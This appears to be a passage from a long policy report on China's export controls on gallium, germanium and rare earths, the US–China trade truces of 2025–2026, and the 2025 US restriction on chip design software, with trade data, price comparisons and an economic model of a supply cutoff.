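On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on military sales remains. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, says the same and adds that general licensing requirements remain.

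| Chinese control | Began | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | August 2023 | Gallium and germanium for all countries | In force |
| Announcement No. 46, first clause | December 2024 | Dual-use items for American military users or purposes | In force |
| Announcement No. 46, second clause | December 2024 | Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

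### Exports fell, but American buyers found other routes

China's exports of unwrought gallium, the basic metal, fell by 94 percent in 2025, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (2026). American customs recorded almost no Chinese gallium after March of that year. But total American imports of the metal rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to about 25 tonnes in 2025, while American companies reported using about 19 tonnes.

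The new supply came mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia. Much of it was probably gallium recovered from semiconductor waste, so it still depended on metal that China had exported earlier. The import figures may also count some metal twice, because companies move it between their own plants in different countries.

Besides importing gallium metal, the United States depends on the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. CSIS estimates that, with these included, the country may use as much as 200 tonnes of gallium a year. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter in 2025. AXT, an American company that makes the wafers in China, said it had received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for customers in the United States.

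Germanium followed a similar course. Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) reports that China's exports of germanium metal in the first nine months of the year fell from about 37 tonnes in 2023 to 19 tonnes in 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. American imports of the metal fell by two thirds in 2025, to 7 tonnes. Imports of germanium dioxide rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, offsetting more than a third of that fall, but Tolcin attributes the increase mainly to buyers importing ahead of possible tariffs on Canada.

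Some Chinese metal also reached the United States illegally. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries. Shipments are easy to hide because many customers need only small amounts. More than ten Chinese ministries had begun a joint crackdown in May.

Legal trade in germanium is hard to distinguish from rerouting. Belgium and Germany took just over half of China's germanium metal exports in the first nine months of 2025, and Silverado Policy Accelerator's *U.S. Imports of Germanium* (2025) shows the same two countries supplying a larger share of American imports. Both countries process germanium themselves, so these figures do not prove they were passing on Chinese metal.

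The controls also hurt companies outside the United States. South Korean companies waited months for gallium licences, some of which China refused. The German adhesives maker Henkel told customers that it could not meet its delivery obligations because Chinese restrictions had disrupted its supply of antimony.

### One metal with two prices

In June 2023 gallium sold for about $240 a kilogram in China, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). The price in Rotterdam reached $687 in May 2025, and by April 2026 buyers outside China were paying a record $1,850. In August 2026 S&P Global put the price at about $2,100 outside China and $300 inside. In August 2025 germanium cost about $4,000 a kilogram in the United States and Europe but $2,041 in China, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce*.

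The price gap is strong evidence that the controls worked. If companies could ship gallium freely, traders would buy it in China and sell it abroad until the two prices nearly matched. Instead, Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Apr 2026* (2026) records that Chinese gallium producers' stocks rose by 65 percent in one month in spring 2026. Part of the gap has other causes, since Chinese solar manufacturers were using less gallium and foreign companies may have been stockpiling it.

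These prices had little effect on most manufacturers' costs. At $2,100 a kilogram, the 19 tonnes of gallium that American companies reported using in 2025 would cost about $40 million. Hart and Funaiole describe scarce supply as well as higher prices, but they do not identify an American factory that closed as a result, as a Ford factory did when it ran short of magnets.

### Why the suspension brought so little relief

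Chinese exports of gallium had not recovered by May 2026, six months after the suspension began. Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to favour Chinese makers of gallium-based chips, and a desire to keep leverage over Washington.

A backlog became a less convincing explanation as the months passed. Concern about military use fits AXT's experience, because China treats AXT's American customers as dual-use buyers and still bans military sales. That concern could also explain why China held back raw metal from other countries, which could resell it to the United States. But restricting supply also helps Chinese manufacturers and preserves China's leverage, so the trade figures are not enough to determine which motive mattered most.

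The 94 percent fall may also overstate the total decline. China's exports of wrought gallium, a separate customs category, were 130 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Feb 2026* (2026). Exporters may have shipped some metal in that form instead.

### What a complete cutoff would cost the United States

A month before the ban, the US Geological Survey published a model of what would happen if China stopped all its exports of both metals, to every country, for a year. Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, first estimated how much supply the rest of the world would lose after using available stocks and spare production capacity. They then calculated the new price from the elasticity of demand, which measures how much buyers cut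 back when the price rises:

P′ / P = (1 − n)^(1 / ε)

Here P is the old price, P′ the new price, n the share of supply lost and ε the elasticity. For gallium, n is 0.395 and ε is −0.53, so the price rises to about 2.6 times its old level. For germanium, other countries have more stocks and production of their own, so they lose only 5.5 percent of their supply and the price rises by 26 percent.

Nassar and colleagues then estimated the damage to American industry, assuming that the United States would lose the same share of its supply as every other country outside China. They used a table of trade among 405 American industries to find the pattern of production closest to the original that the remaining gallium and germanium could support. Only the part of each industry that uses the metals had to shrink directly, but that part's customers and suppliers could lose business too.

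| Cutoff | Baseline loss of US GDP | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

Higher prices cause only 6 percent of the gallium loss, and the shortage causes the rest. Nearly half of the loss falls on American semiconductor manufacturers. CSIS's statement that an embargo could cost $8 billion uses the model's high-impact case rather than the baseline.

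The model's estimate of the loss could be too high or too low. The model assumes that downstream companies cannot switch products, for instance from wireless equipment to optical fibre, which raises the estimate, but it also leaves out foreign-made components that might stop arriving, which lowers it. Nassar and colleagues were unsure whether idle gallium plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan could restart quickly, and Schnebele still estimated no output from them in 2025.

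The United States fared better than in the model's cutoff, since its imports of gallium metal rose. Yet the price outside China reached about seven times its 2023 level. In the formula, a sevenfold increase corresponds to a 64 percent loss of supply, but it could also mean that buyers were less willing to cut back than the model assumes. Nassar and colleagues warn that their elasticity for gallium may be too high for the short run.

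The estimate also shows that China can cause damage cheaply. At the average price American importers paid in 2022, the gallium in the modelled cutoff was worth about $70 million, less than a fortieth of the $3.1 billion American loss. But that loss is only about 0.013 percent of American GDP. The estimate Fishman cites for losing 30 percent of the neodymium supply is more than a hundred times larger, so gallium gives China far less power over the American economy as a whole than neodymium does.

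### How far new suppliers had got by late 2026

China's share of primary gallium production was still 99 percent in 2025. Three of the projects that could reduce it have published annual targets:

| Project | Planned output a year | Announced funding | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, Wagerup, Australia | 100 tonnes | Up to $200 million in low-cost finance | First output due in late 2026 |
| Metlen, Agios Nikolaos, Greece | 50 tonnes | €295.5 million, including bauxite and alumina | Commercial output due in the third quarter of 2027, full output in 2028 |
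| Rio Tinto, Arvida, Canada | 4 tonnes, then 40 | Up to C$18.95 million in public money for the pilot | Pilot in 2027, full plant by 2029 |

The US government and a private investor are putting $450 million into Atalco's alumina site in Gramercy, Louisiana, to build the country's first large gallium refinery. Korea Zinc has bought a smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, where it plans a $7.43 billion complex that would recover gallium, germanium and other metals.

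Few of these plants were close to full production. S&P Global expected annual gallium capacity outside China and Russia to reach 20 tonnes by the end of 2026, then 280 tonnes in 2028 and 386 tonnes in 2030 if every project stays on schedule. The 2030 capacity would cover about a third of demand outside the two countries. For germanium, capacity outside China would rise from 31 to 126 tonnes and meet about half of demand.

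Even a one-third market share for suppliers outside China would weaken China's position considerably. In the substitution formula used earlier, with the same illustrative elasticity of 5, losing suppliers with 99 percent of the market raises an input's cost by 216 percent, while losing suppliers with 65 percent raises it by only 30 percent. But reaching that one-third share would have taken about seven years from the first licences, whereas Britain replaced most of its German optical glass in less than two.

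The new gallium plants would also struggle if China began exporting freely again. S&P Global estimates that they need $620 to $700 a kilogram to earn a normal return and $420 to $460 to keep running, while gallium sells for about $300 in China. The consultancy Cleantech Group finds that no alternative will match global costs within 15 years. New germanium plants have better prospects because they need $2,100 to $2,300 a kilogram, only slightly more than the Chinese price in August 2025.

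Governments could cover the gap between $300 and the full cost of production with a modest subsidy, $64–80 million a year for 200 tonnes of gallium. Long-term customers can provide some of the same security. Metlen has sold a quarter of its planned output to an American technology company, according to movetheneedle.news' *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). It has also sold up to 16 percent to a Japanese chemical company, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*. European customers have been more reluctant to commit, even though European public money is helping to pay for the plant.

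### Did the ban change American chip policy?

Washington eased no major chip rule in the ban's first four months, before China restricted rare earths in April 2025, and this is the best evidence that the ban won little. By the time Washington made concessions, such as dropping the licence requirement for chip design software in July, American manufacturers were already short of rare-earth magnets. In the November 2025 truce, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which was less than two months old, but left the December 2024 chip controls in place.

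On this reading, the ban mainly showed what China could do. Gallium suited that purpose because a cutoff threatens American weapons production while doing little harm to China's own economy. The ban also resembles the Soviet manganese embargo in that Beijing did not publicly demand that Washington repeal a particular chip rule. China's market share was far larger than the Soviet Union's, so market share alone does not explain why the American controls survived both times.

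Arguably, the ban also strengthened China's bargaining position. The White House named gallium, germanium and antimony in its account of the truce, so it evidently wanted supplies restored. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) judges that China's mineral controls as a whole helped make Washington back down in 2025. The ban may also have deterred the United States from imposing other restrictions, but the record would not show it.

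American needs have grown since then. One battery of the American missile defence system THAAD contains about 77 kilograms of gallium, and Iranian strikes reportedly damaged or destroyed several of these systems in early 2026. The United Nations University notes that the Pentagon held a reserve of germanium but none of gallium in 2023. China's leverage over defence manufacturers may therefore be greater now than when the ban began, at least until the new plants open.

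Still, the record better supports the view that the ban displayed China's power without changing American chip policy. China's export controls on rare earths are a more likely cause of the 2025 concessions, because they hurt large civilian industries within weeks. The threat of a renewed gallium ban also did not stop Washington from tightening its chip rules in November 2026, days before the ban's suspension was due to expire.

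China extended the suspension anyway. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip rule went further. But if Chinese gallium exports were still as low as they had been in the spring, reinstating the ban would have reduced American buyers' supply only a little further.

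## Rare earths and the trade truces of 2025 and 2026

China's rare earth controls of April 2025 did far more visible damage than its gallium ban. They halted production at car plants within two months, and the US and Chinese governments have argued about rare earths at most of their major meetings since.

### How new licences stopped car plants

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including an extra 34 percent on Chinese goods. Two days later China announced a 34 percent tariff of its own and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) also covers their alloys, oxides and compounds, and magnets that contain samarium, terbium or dysprosium.

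The rule covered many of the magnets that carmakers buy, even though neodymium, the main rare earth in most strong magnets, is not on the list. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, which are both listed, to neodymium magnets so that they stay strong in the heat of a car's motor.

The licensing requirement applied to exports to every country and took effect the day MOFCOM issued it, so exporters could not apply in advance. The ministry had 45 working days to process an application, so one filed on the first working day after the announcement could have been pending until about 11 June, leaving a foreign buyer without magnets for more than two months.

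Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift in Japan later that month. In early June CLEPA, the association of European car parts makers, said that China had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications filed since April, and that several European production lines had stopped.

Magnet shipments to the United States fell to 46.4 tonnes in May 2025, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The table gives monthly shipments from Chinese customs data.

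| Month | Magnets shipped from China to the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 46 |
| June 2025 | 353 |
| July 2025 | 619 |
| August 2025 | 590 |
| September 2025 | 421 |
| October 2025 | 656 |
| July 2026 | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

China's total magnet exports also fell by about half in April 2025 and by half again in May. Beijing's response to an American tariff hurt Japanese and German manufacturers too, which gave their governments reason to want a settlement and to buy fewer Chinese magnets in future.

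### Geneva, London and Stockholm

By the time negotiators met in Geneva in May 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. Each side agreed to cut its rate by 115 percentage points. According to the White House (2025), China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April.

American officials thought this promise covered the rare earth licences. Beijing could argue that the licences were never a countermeasure against the United States, because MOFCOM had justified them on grounds of national security and non-proliferation and had applied them to every country. On 30 May Trump accused China of violating the agreement. China replied that Washington had broken it first, with new restrictions on chips and chip design software. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had presented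 Geneva as a deal to "eliminate retaliation", but the two governments apparently left without a shared understanding of whether that included the rare earth licences, the most damaging retaliation.

The London talks of 9 and 10 June produced a more direct swap. China would approve eligible applications to export rare earths, and the United States would withdraw several restrictions it had imposed in May, including the licence requirement for chip design software. Trump announced that China would supply "full magnets, and any necessary rare earths" up front, but MOFCOM promised only to approve applications that met its legal requirements.

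Both sides did much of what they had agreed in London. Magnet shipments to the United States rose more than sevenfold in June and rose further in July, and Washington dropped the software requirement in early July. But China reportedly limited the new licences for American manufacturers to six months, so it could restrict supply again without announcing a new control.

Some of the recovery might have come without a deal. The 45 working days MOFCOM had to answer the earliest applications ran out the day after the London talks ended, so many exporters were due an answer in June anyway. But the ministry often misses its deadlines, and shipments recovered so fast that the deal probably mattered.

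In Stockholm in late July, the negotiators agreed to seek a 90-day extension of the tariff pause but announced no new terms for rare earths. Trump signed the extension on 11 August, a day before the pause was due to expire.

### The package of 9 October 2025

On 29 September the United States issued the Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China published six notices with controls of its own. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they covered:

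- five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium)
- equipment for processing rare earths
- rare earth technology, and help from Chinese citizens and companies for rare earth or magnet production abroad
- lithium batteries, graphite anode materials and synthetic diamond
- certain goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths or technology

The last of these extended Chinese export control law furthest beyond China's borders. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese licence for foreign-made magnets, and for parts containing them, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. For example, a Korean factory would need a Chinese licence to ship a $200 motor to Germany if the motor's magnets contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

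The notice also covered a material used to deposit thin layers of metal on chips. MOFCOM would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on exports for AI research with potential military uses. It would in principle reject applications to export to foreign military users.

Much of China's system resembles American law. The United States has a foreign direct product rule and also controls foreign goods that contain enough American material, usually 25 percent by value. The Chinese threshold was far lower, though American rules for some advanced chip equipment have no minimum. China also used the 50 percent ownership test that the United States had just adopted.

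Beijing may have written the package in response to the Affiliates Rule, as Pillsbury suggests, but officials had probably prepared at least some of the six detailed notices beforehand, since ten days is little time to draft them all. In *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), Baskaran called the controls China's strictest yet and pointed to the leverage they gave Beijing before Trump and Xi met. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can prepare a control and wait for an occasion to announce it.

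China would have had difficulty enforcing the foreign-goods rule. Each company in a supply chain was supposed to declare to the next what share of an item's value came from Chinese rare earths, but few manufacturers know this for every part they buy. China's main sanction against a company that ignored the rule would have been to withhold its next shipment. That threat could still make a magnet buyer comply, much as foreign chipmakers follow American rules to keep their access to American technology.

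Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The parts of the notice covering foreign goods with Chinese content or technology were not due to take effect until 1 December, so no foreign manufacturer had to comply with them.

### What the Busan truce changed

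The two governments never published a joint text of the Busan agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the agreement "a massive victory" that would "effectively eliminate" China's current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. It also said the general licences promised for gallium and germanium would cover rare earths. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that China's account did not mention general licences. MOFCOM announced only that it would suspend the October measures for a year while the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule.

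The White House text has changed. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* quotes an earlier version promising the removal of controls China imposed "in April 2025 and October 2022", while the later version refers to controls imposed "since 2023". April 2025 is when China introduced the rare earth licences, which it has never said it would end.

The table compares what the truce did to the main measures on each side.

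| Measure | Introduced | Effect of the truce |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| China's October package | October 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| China's extra 24 percent tariff on American goods | April 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American companies | April 2025 | Suspended for a year |
| A similar Chinese ban covering 15 American companies | March 2025 | Ended |
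| China's retaliatory tariffs on American farm goods | March 2025 | Ended |
| US tariff over fentanyl | February and March 2025 | Cut from 20 to 10 percent |
| China's licensing of seven rare earths | April 2025 | No announced change |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military | December 2024 | No change |

As bargaining theory predicted, the two governments mostly suspended controls rather than ending them. China did end a few measures, but this differs little from suspending them, because it could reintroduce a tariff on chicken or put a company back on a list within days.

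The two most important controls that the governments suspended were among the newest. At the time of the Busan meeting, the Affiliates Rule was 31 days old and the Chinese package was 21 days old. Each government kept most of its older controls, so the truce brought export controls back close to where they were in mid-September 2025.

This makes it hard to count concessions. A government that expects a negotiation has a reason to introduce a new control and then trade it away, giving up little. If both sides do this, a deal can contain many concessions and change very little. The tariff cuts were more substantial, and so was including the Affiliates Rule in the talks at all. Morrison Foerster points out that Washington had not previously treated the timing of a published BIS rule as something to settle with Beijing, let alone the timing of a rule that did not single out China.

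China was slow to carry out the part of the deal that Washington wanted most. In December 2025 MOFCOM confirmed that it had approved some general licences, but it kept the licensing system. Pillsbury described the arrangement as "a conditional pause, not a full rollback", and American complaints over the following year were largely about the difference between the two.

### The Beijing summit and the June listings

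When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, rare earths were still in short supply. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, China agreed to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about its restrictions on the sale of rare earth processing equipment and technology.

This promise was much vaguer than the one Washington announced after Busan. If China had already removed its controls in practice, as the White House said it would, there would have been little left to address. Formal controls were also only part of the problem, since the list includes neodymium, which neither the April rules nor the October package controlled as a separate element. American officials may have meant neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium, or they may have run into delays that no published rule explains.

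China made more precise commitments to buy American goods. It approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and agreed to buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year through 2028, on top of its earlier soybean commitment. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade but limited it to "non-sensitive goods", which seems to exclude the controls in dispute.

A month later the Pentagon designated leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the Chinese military. On 22 June China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and barred 46 from government procurement. Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* that the ten included MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California, and USA Rare Earth. The ban also forbids companies outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to the ten companies.

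China retaliated against companies that the United States was counting on to end its dependence on Chinese supply. A new magnet factory needs dysprosium, terbium and specialised machinery, and China is the main source of all three. A dominant supplier can therefore keep alternatives weak by refusing to equip its future competitors, and also by exporting cheaply, which is the method Clayton and colleagues had in mind.

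The truce remained in effect. China had chosen a step that would hurt two politically important companies but was too small to justify ending the truce.

### The autumn meetings and the two-month extension

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, that the truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, would run until 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent as wanting "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He said China was buying soybeans as promised but falling short on other farm products.

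The summit produced plans for mutual tariff cuts, American coal exports and communication about AI. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that the tariff cuts would cover $30 billion of goods. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) describes a $60 billion package, probably because it counts both countries' cuts, and reports that the governments had not finalised the package by November.

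On 6 November Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that Beijing had to carry out its Busan commitments on rare earths, other minerals and farm purchases. He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. Three days later, one day before the old deadline, China formally extended its side of the truce, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). It kept the extra 24 percent tariff on American goods suspended but left a 10 percent tariff in place, as Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports.

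Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen in mid-November. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce. China nevertheless extended its suspension of the gallium ban the following week. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

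### What shorter renewals suggest about trust

The pauses in this dispute have lasted 90 days, 90 days, one year and now two months. The latest is the shortest, probably because each government doubts the other will deliver. Washington had waited a year for the mineral supplies it thought it had secured at Busan. A two-month deal lets it reconsider its own concessions much sooner.

Yet either government could end a one-year suspension early, so its length matters mainly because it sets when restrictions return if nobody acts. Under the Busan truce, the Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically after a year unless BIS changed the date, and it will now return on 10 January unless BIS changes the date again. A short renewal forces the two governments to decide again soon, and the truce could break down through delay or disagreement within either government.

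The extension may have been short because of the diplomatic schedule. Two months covers both the Shenzhen and Miami summits, and the negotiators, who were working on a larger tariff deal, may have wanted a deadline close enough to keep up the pressure. This fits Bessent's remarks in September, so the two-month term by itself is only weak evidence of falling trust. Another renewal of a month or two in January, with no summit ahead and no larger deal in sight, would be stronger evidence.

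China's suspension of the October package ends 17 days before its suspension of the gallium ban, the same gap as under the original November deadlines. Whether or not Beijing planned it, the gap lets Chinese officials see what Washington does about the Affiliates Rule before they decide on gallium.

A two-month truce is too short for manufacturers to plan a magnet factory or redesign a motor. A company that applied for a dysprosium licence on 10 November could still be within MOFCOM's 45-working-day review period when the truce expires. Cautious buyers will therefore build up stocks and look for other suppliers, even if the governments keep renewing the truce. Short renewals may preserve each government's leverage in the next round of talks while speeding up the long-term decline of China's chokepoint.

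### Which shortages continued

Chinese magnet shipments to the United States in August 2026 were 11 times their May 2025 low, but 13 percent lower than a year earlier and 20 percent lower than in July. The research firm Capital Economics told the Financial Times that China "appears willing to test the limits of the truce" by approving licences more slowly.

The August figures alone do not prove that China was targeting the United States. MiningMX reports that shipments to Japan fell by 17 percent and those to Germany by 22 percent over the same year, both more than shipments to the United States. China had tightened its rules for Japanese firms after a dispute over Taiwan, but that does not explain the fall in shipments to Germany. Weak demand or a general slowdown in licensing could explain part of the fall in all three countries.

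Better evidence of targeting comes from the first half of the year, when China's total magnet exports reached a record while it "throttled" supplies to the United States, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026). China's rare earth exports fell 8.7 percent by weight in the first ten months of 2026, ПРАЙМ reports in *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). Selling more magnets and less of the material for making them would suit a government that wants to keep magnet production at home, though changes in demand could produce the same pattern.

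Prices suggest a severe shortage of the heavier elements outside China. In late October 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about $4,100 a kilogram in North America and terbium oxide about $8,100, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), which cites S&P Global. Dysprosium oxide had sold for less than $300 a kilogram in China in 2025. As with gallium, traders would have closed most of a gap like this if they had been able to export freely.

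Military users had the worst access because the truce left China's December 2024 ban on military sales in place. The German law firm GvW (2025) advised that the ban also prohibits European companies from reselling Chinese magnets to the American military. Weapons makers need samarium-cobalt magnets, which withstand the heat inside missiles and jet aircraft, and yttrium for heat-resistant coatings on turbine blades. Samarium and yttrium are both on the April 2025 list.

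The ban also causes problems for civilian buyers. Many aerospace suppliers make parts for both airliners and fighter jets, and a Chinese official who suspects that a magnet will end up in a fighter has legal grounds to refuse the licence. Pillsbury reported that Beijing was considering a "validated end-user" system that would make importing easier for approved civilian companies but not for military suppliers. Such a system would help carmakers but require American companies to tell MOFCOM a great deal about their customers.

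Beijing can ease supplies to civilian industry while withholding them from weapons makers, so that fewer American companies demand a tougher response but American rearmament still slows. Grinberg's wartime theory would predict this, since magnets for missiles add to military strength much sooner than magnets for cars. One drawback for China is that the policy gives the Pentagon a strong reason to pay for other sources.

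### American efforts to build supply

The largest early American measure was a deal with MP Materials in July 2025. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's stock and guaranteed it a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium, nearly twice the Chinese market price at the time. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. The department also promised that buyers would take all the magnets from a new plant for ten years.

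The price guarantee protects MP Materials from a price collapse like the one that closed gallium plants outside China. If Beijing floods the market with neodymium, MP Materials will still earn enough to keep operating, and American taxpayers will bear the cost.

Washington has also supported other companies, including USA Rare Earth, which announced about $1.6 billion in planned government funding and loans in January 2026. In February the administration launched Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals worth about $12 billion. A stockpile could help sooner than a mine if there is material to buy. At 2026 prices outside China, stockpiling dysprosium and terbium would be expensive, and large government purchases could leave less for manufacturers.

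MP Materials expects to start commissioning its new plant in 2028 and plans to have the capacity to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year once it opens. In July 2026, the United States was importing magnets directly from China at a rate of about 7,700 tonnes a year. The planned capacity is larger than that, but the import figure excludes the many magnets that American companies import inside finished motors and electronics.

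The heavier elements, dysprosium and terbium, are the harder problem, because China's April licences control both and the ore at Mountain Pass contains little of either. Global Rift reports a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that output of the lighter neodymium and praseodymium outside China will grow about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030 and still leave a shortfall of 36 percent. Even if the United States became nearly self-sufficient in neodymium, it could still depend on China for the heavier elements that let a magnet work in a hot engine. Some manufacturers are redesigning magnets to use less dysprosium and terbium, which may help sooner than new mines.

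If this capacity arrives on schedule, China's position will weaken noticeably around 2028 to 2030. Beijing therefore has a reason to seek concessions before then, but each new restriction makes it easier for American companies to raise money for alternatives. China's behaviour since Busan is consistent with a compromise between pressing for concessions and discouraging alternatives. It has supplied enough magnets to keep most factories running, while keeping the United States short of the heavier elements and hampering companies that might develop other sources.

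### Did the shortage cause the American concessions?

The order of events supports the view that China's rare earth controls led the United States to ease its own export restrictions. Car plants stopped in May 2025, the presidents spoke on 5 June, and within about a month the United States had withdrawn restrictions it had introduced only weeks before. American officials said they wanted magnets. In London, each side agreed to ease its export controls in return for the other doing the same, so the link between pressure and concession is clearer there than at any other point in the sequence.

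The Geneva truce is much weaker evidence. Tariffs of 145 percent were also hurting American retailers and importers, and Trump had begun exempting products such as smartphones in April, before the magnet shortage became serious. The European Union and Japan later negotiated American tariffs of 15 percent without a comparable chokepoint. The United States would probably have cut its highest tariffs on China in any case, though perhaps later or by less.

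Busan falls somewhere between the two. China's threat to extend its controls to foreign-made goods gave Washington a strong reason to suspend the Affiliates Rule. But American and foreign companies also disliked the rule because they would have had to investigate the ownership of thousands of customers, so the administration might have delayed or narrowed it even without pressure from Beijing. China may have suspended the October package because it faced a 100 percent tariff, or because it had never intended to enforce all of it.

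Public statements don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because the White House had an interest in presenting each meeting as a victory and MOFCOM in promising as little as possible. Grinberg could check such explanations for the First World War against British government records. Until similar American and Chinese records become available, the London meeting remains the best evidence that the rare earth controls changed American policy, though the restrictions Washington withdrew there were only weeks old.

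## The chip design software ban of 2025

In May 2025 the United States responded to China's magnet controls by restricting chip design (EDA) software, a chokepoint of its own. BIS told the three companies that dominate the market that they needed a licence to supply the software to China. It withdrew the requirement on 2 July, three weeks after the London talks.

### What the software does

An advanced chip has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to draw by hand. Instead, they write code that describes what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the code into a layout that a factory can print. Engineers check the design at every stage, because an error they find only after manufacturing can delay the chip by months and cost millions of dollars.

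| Stage | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Functional verification | Simulates the code to find out whether the chip would behave as intended |
| Logic synthesis | Converts the code into a network of simple circuits |
| Placement and routing | Gives each circuit a position and draws the wires between them |
| Timing and power checks | Calculates how the wires slow down signals and whether every part gets enough power |
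| Physical verification | Compares the layout with the circuit and with the factory's manufacturing rules |

Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and the software arm of Germany's Siemens sell most chip design software. Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* puts their 2021 world market shares at 32, 30 and 13 percent, respectively. Their combined share of the Chinese market is above 70 percent. Siemens is strongest in physical verification. DQIndia's *China revenue at risk as US curbs slam EDA giants* cites a Chinese report that more than 90 percent of chip designers use Siemens's Calibre tools.

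The three companies' position depends heavily on chipmakers approving their tools. A chipmaker such as TSMC tests and approves particular tools for each manufacturing process, and it works with the software companies long before the process is ready for customers. A designer who chooses a cheaper, unapproved tool saves a little on software but risks a chip that doesn't work.

The factory also gives designers a set of files called a process design kit, which describes its transistors, wires and layout rules. Each kit works with certain tools, often in certain versions. When the factory improves its process, it issues a new kit, and the designer may need newer software to use it.

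A ban hurts even companies that already have the software. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) explains that the May restrictions did not cover installed copies but prohibited updates, patches and other services. A Chinese company could probably finish a chip that was nearly ready, but it would have more trouble starting one on a new process. Its copies would also eventually stop working, because customers usually license the software for a few years at a time.

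### The letters of late May

Cadence received its letter on 23 May. TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* quotes the company's filing, which said Cadence now needed a licence whenever a party to a transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user in any country. The letter covered two broad export control categories, 3D991 for software and 3E991 for technology. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" of military use as the reason for the requirement.

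According to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025), Siemens was also notified on 23 May and restricted access to everything in the same two categories.

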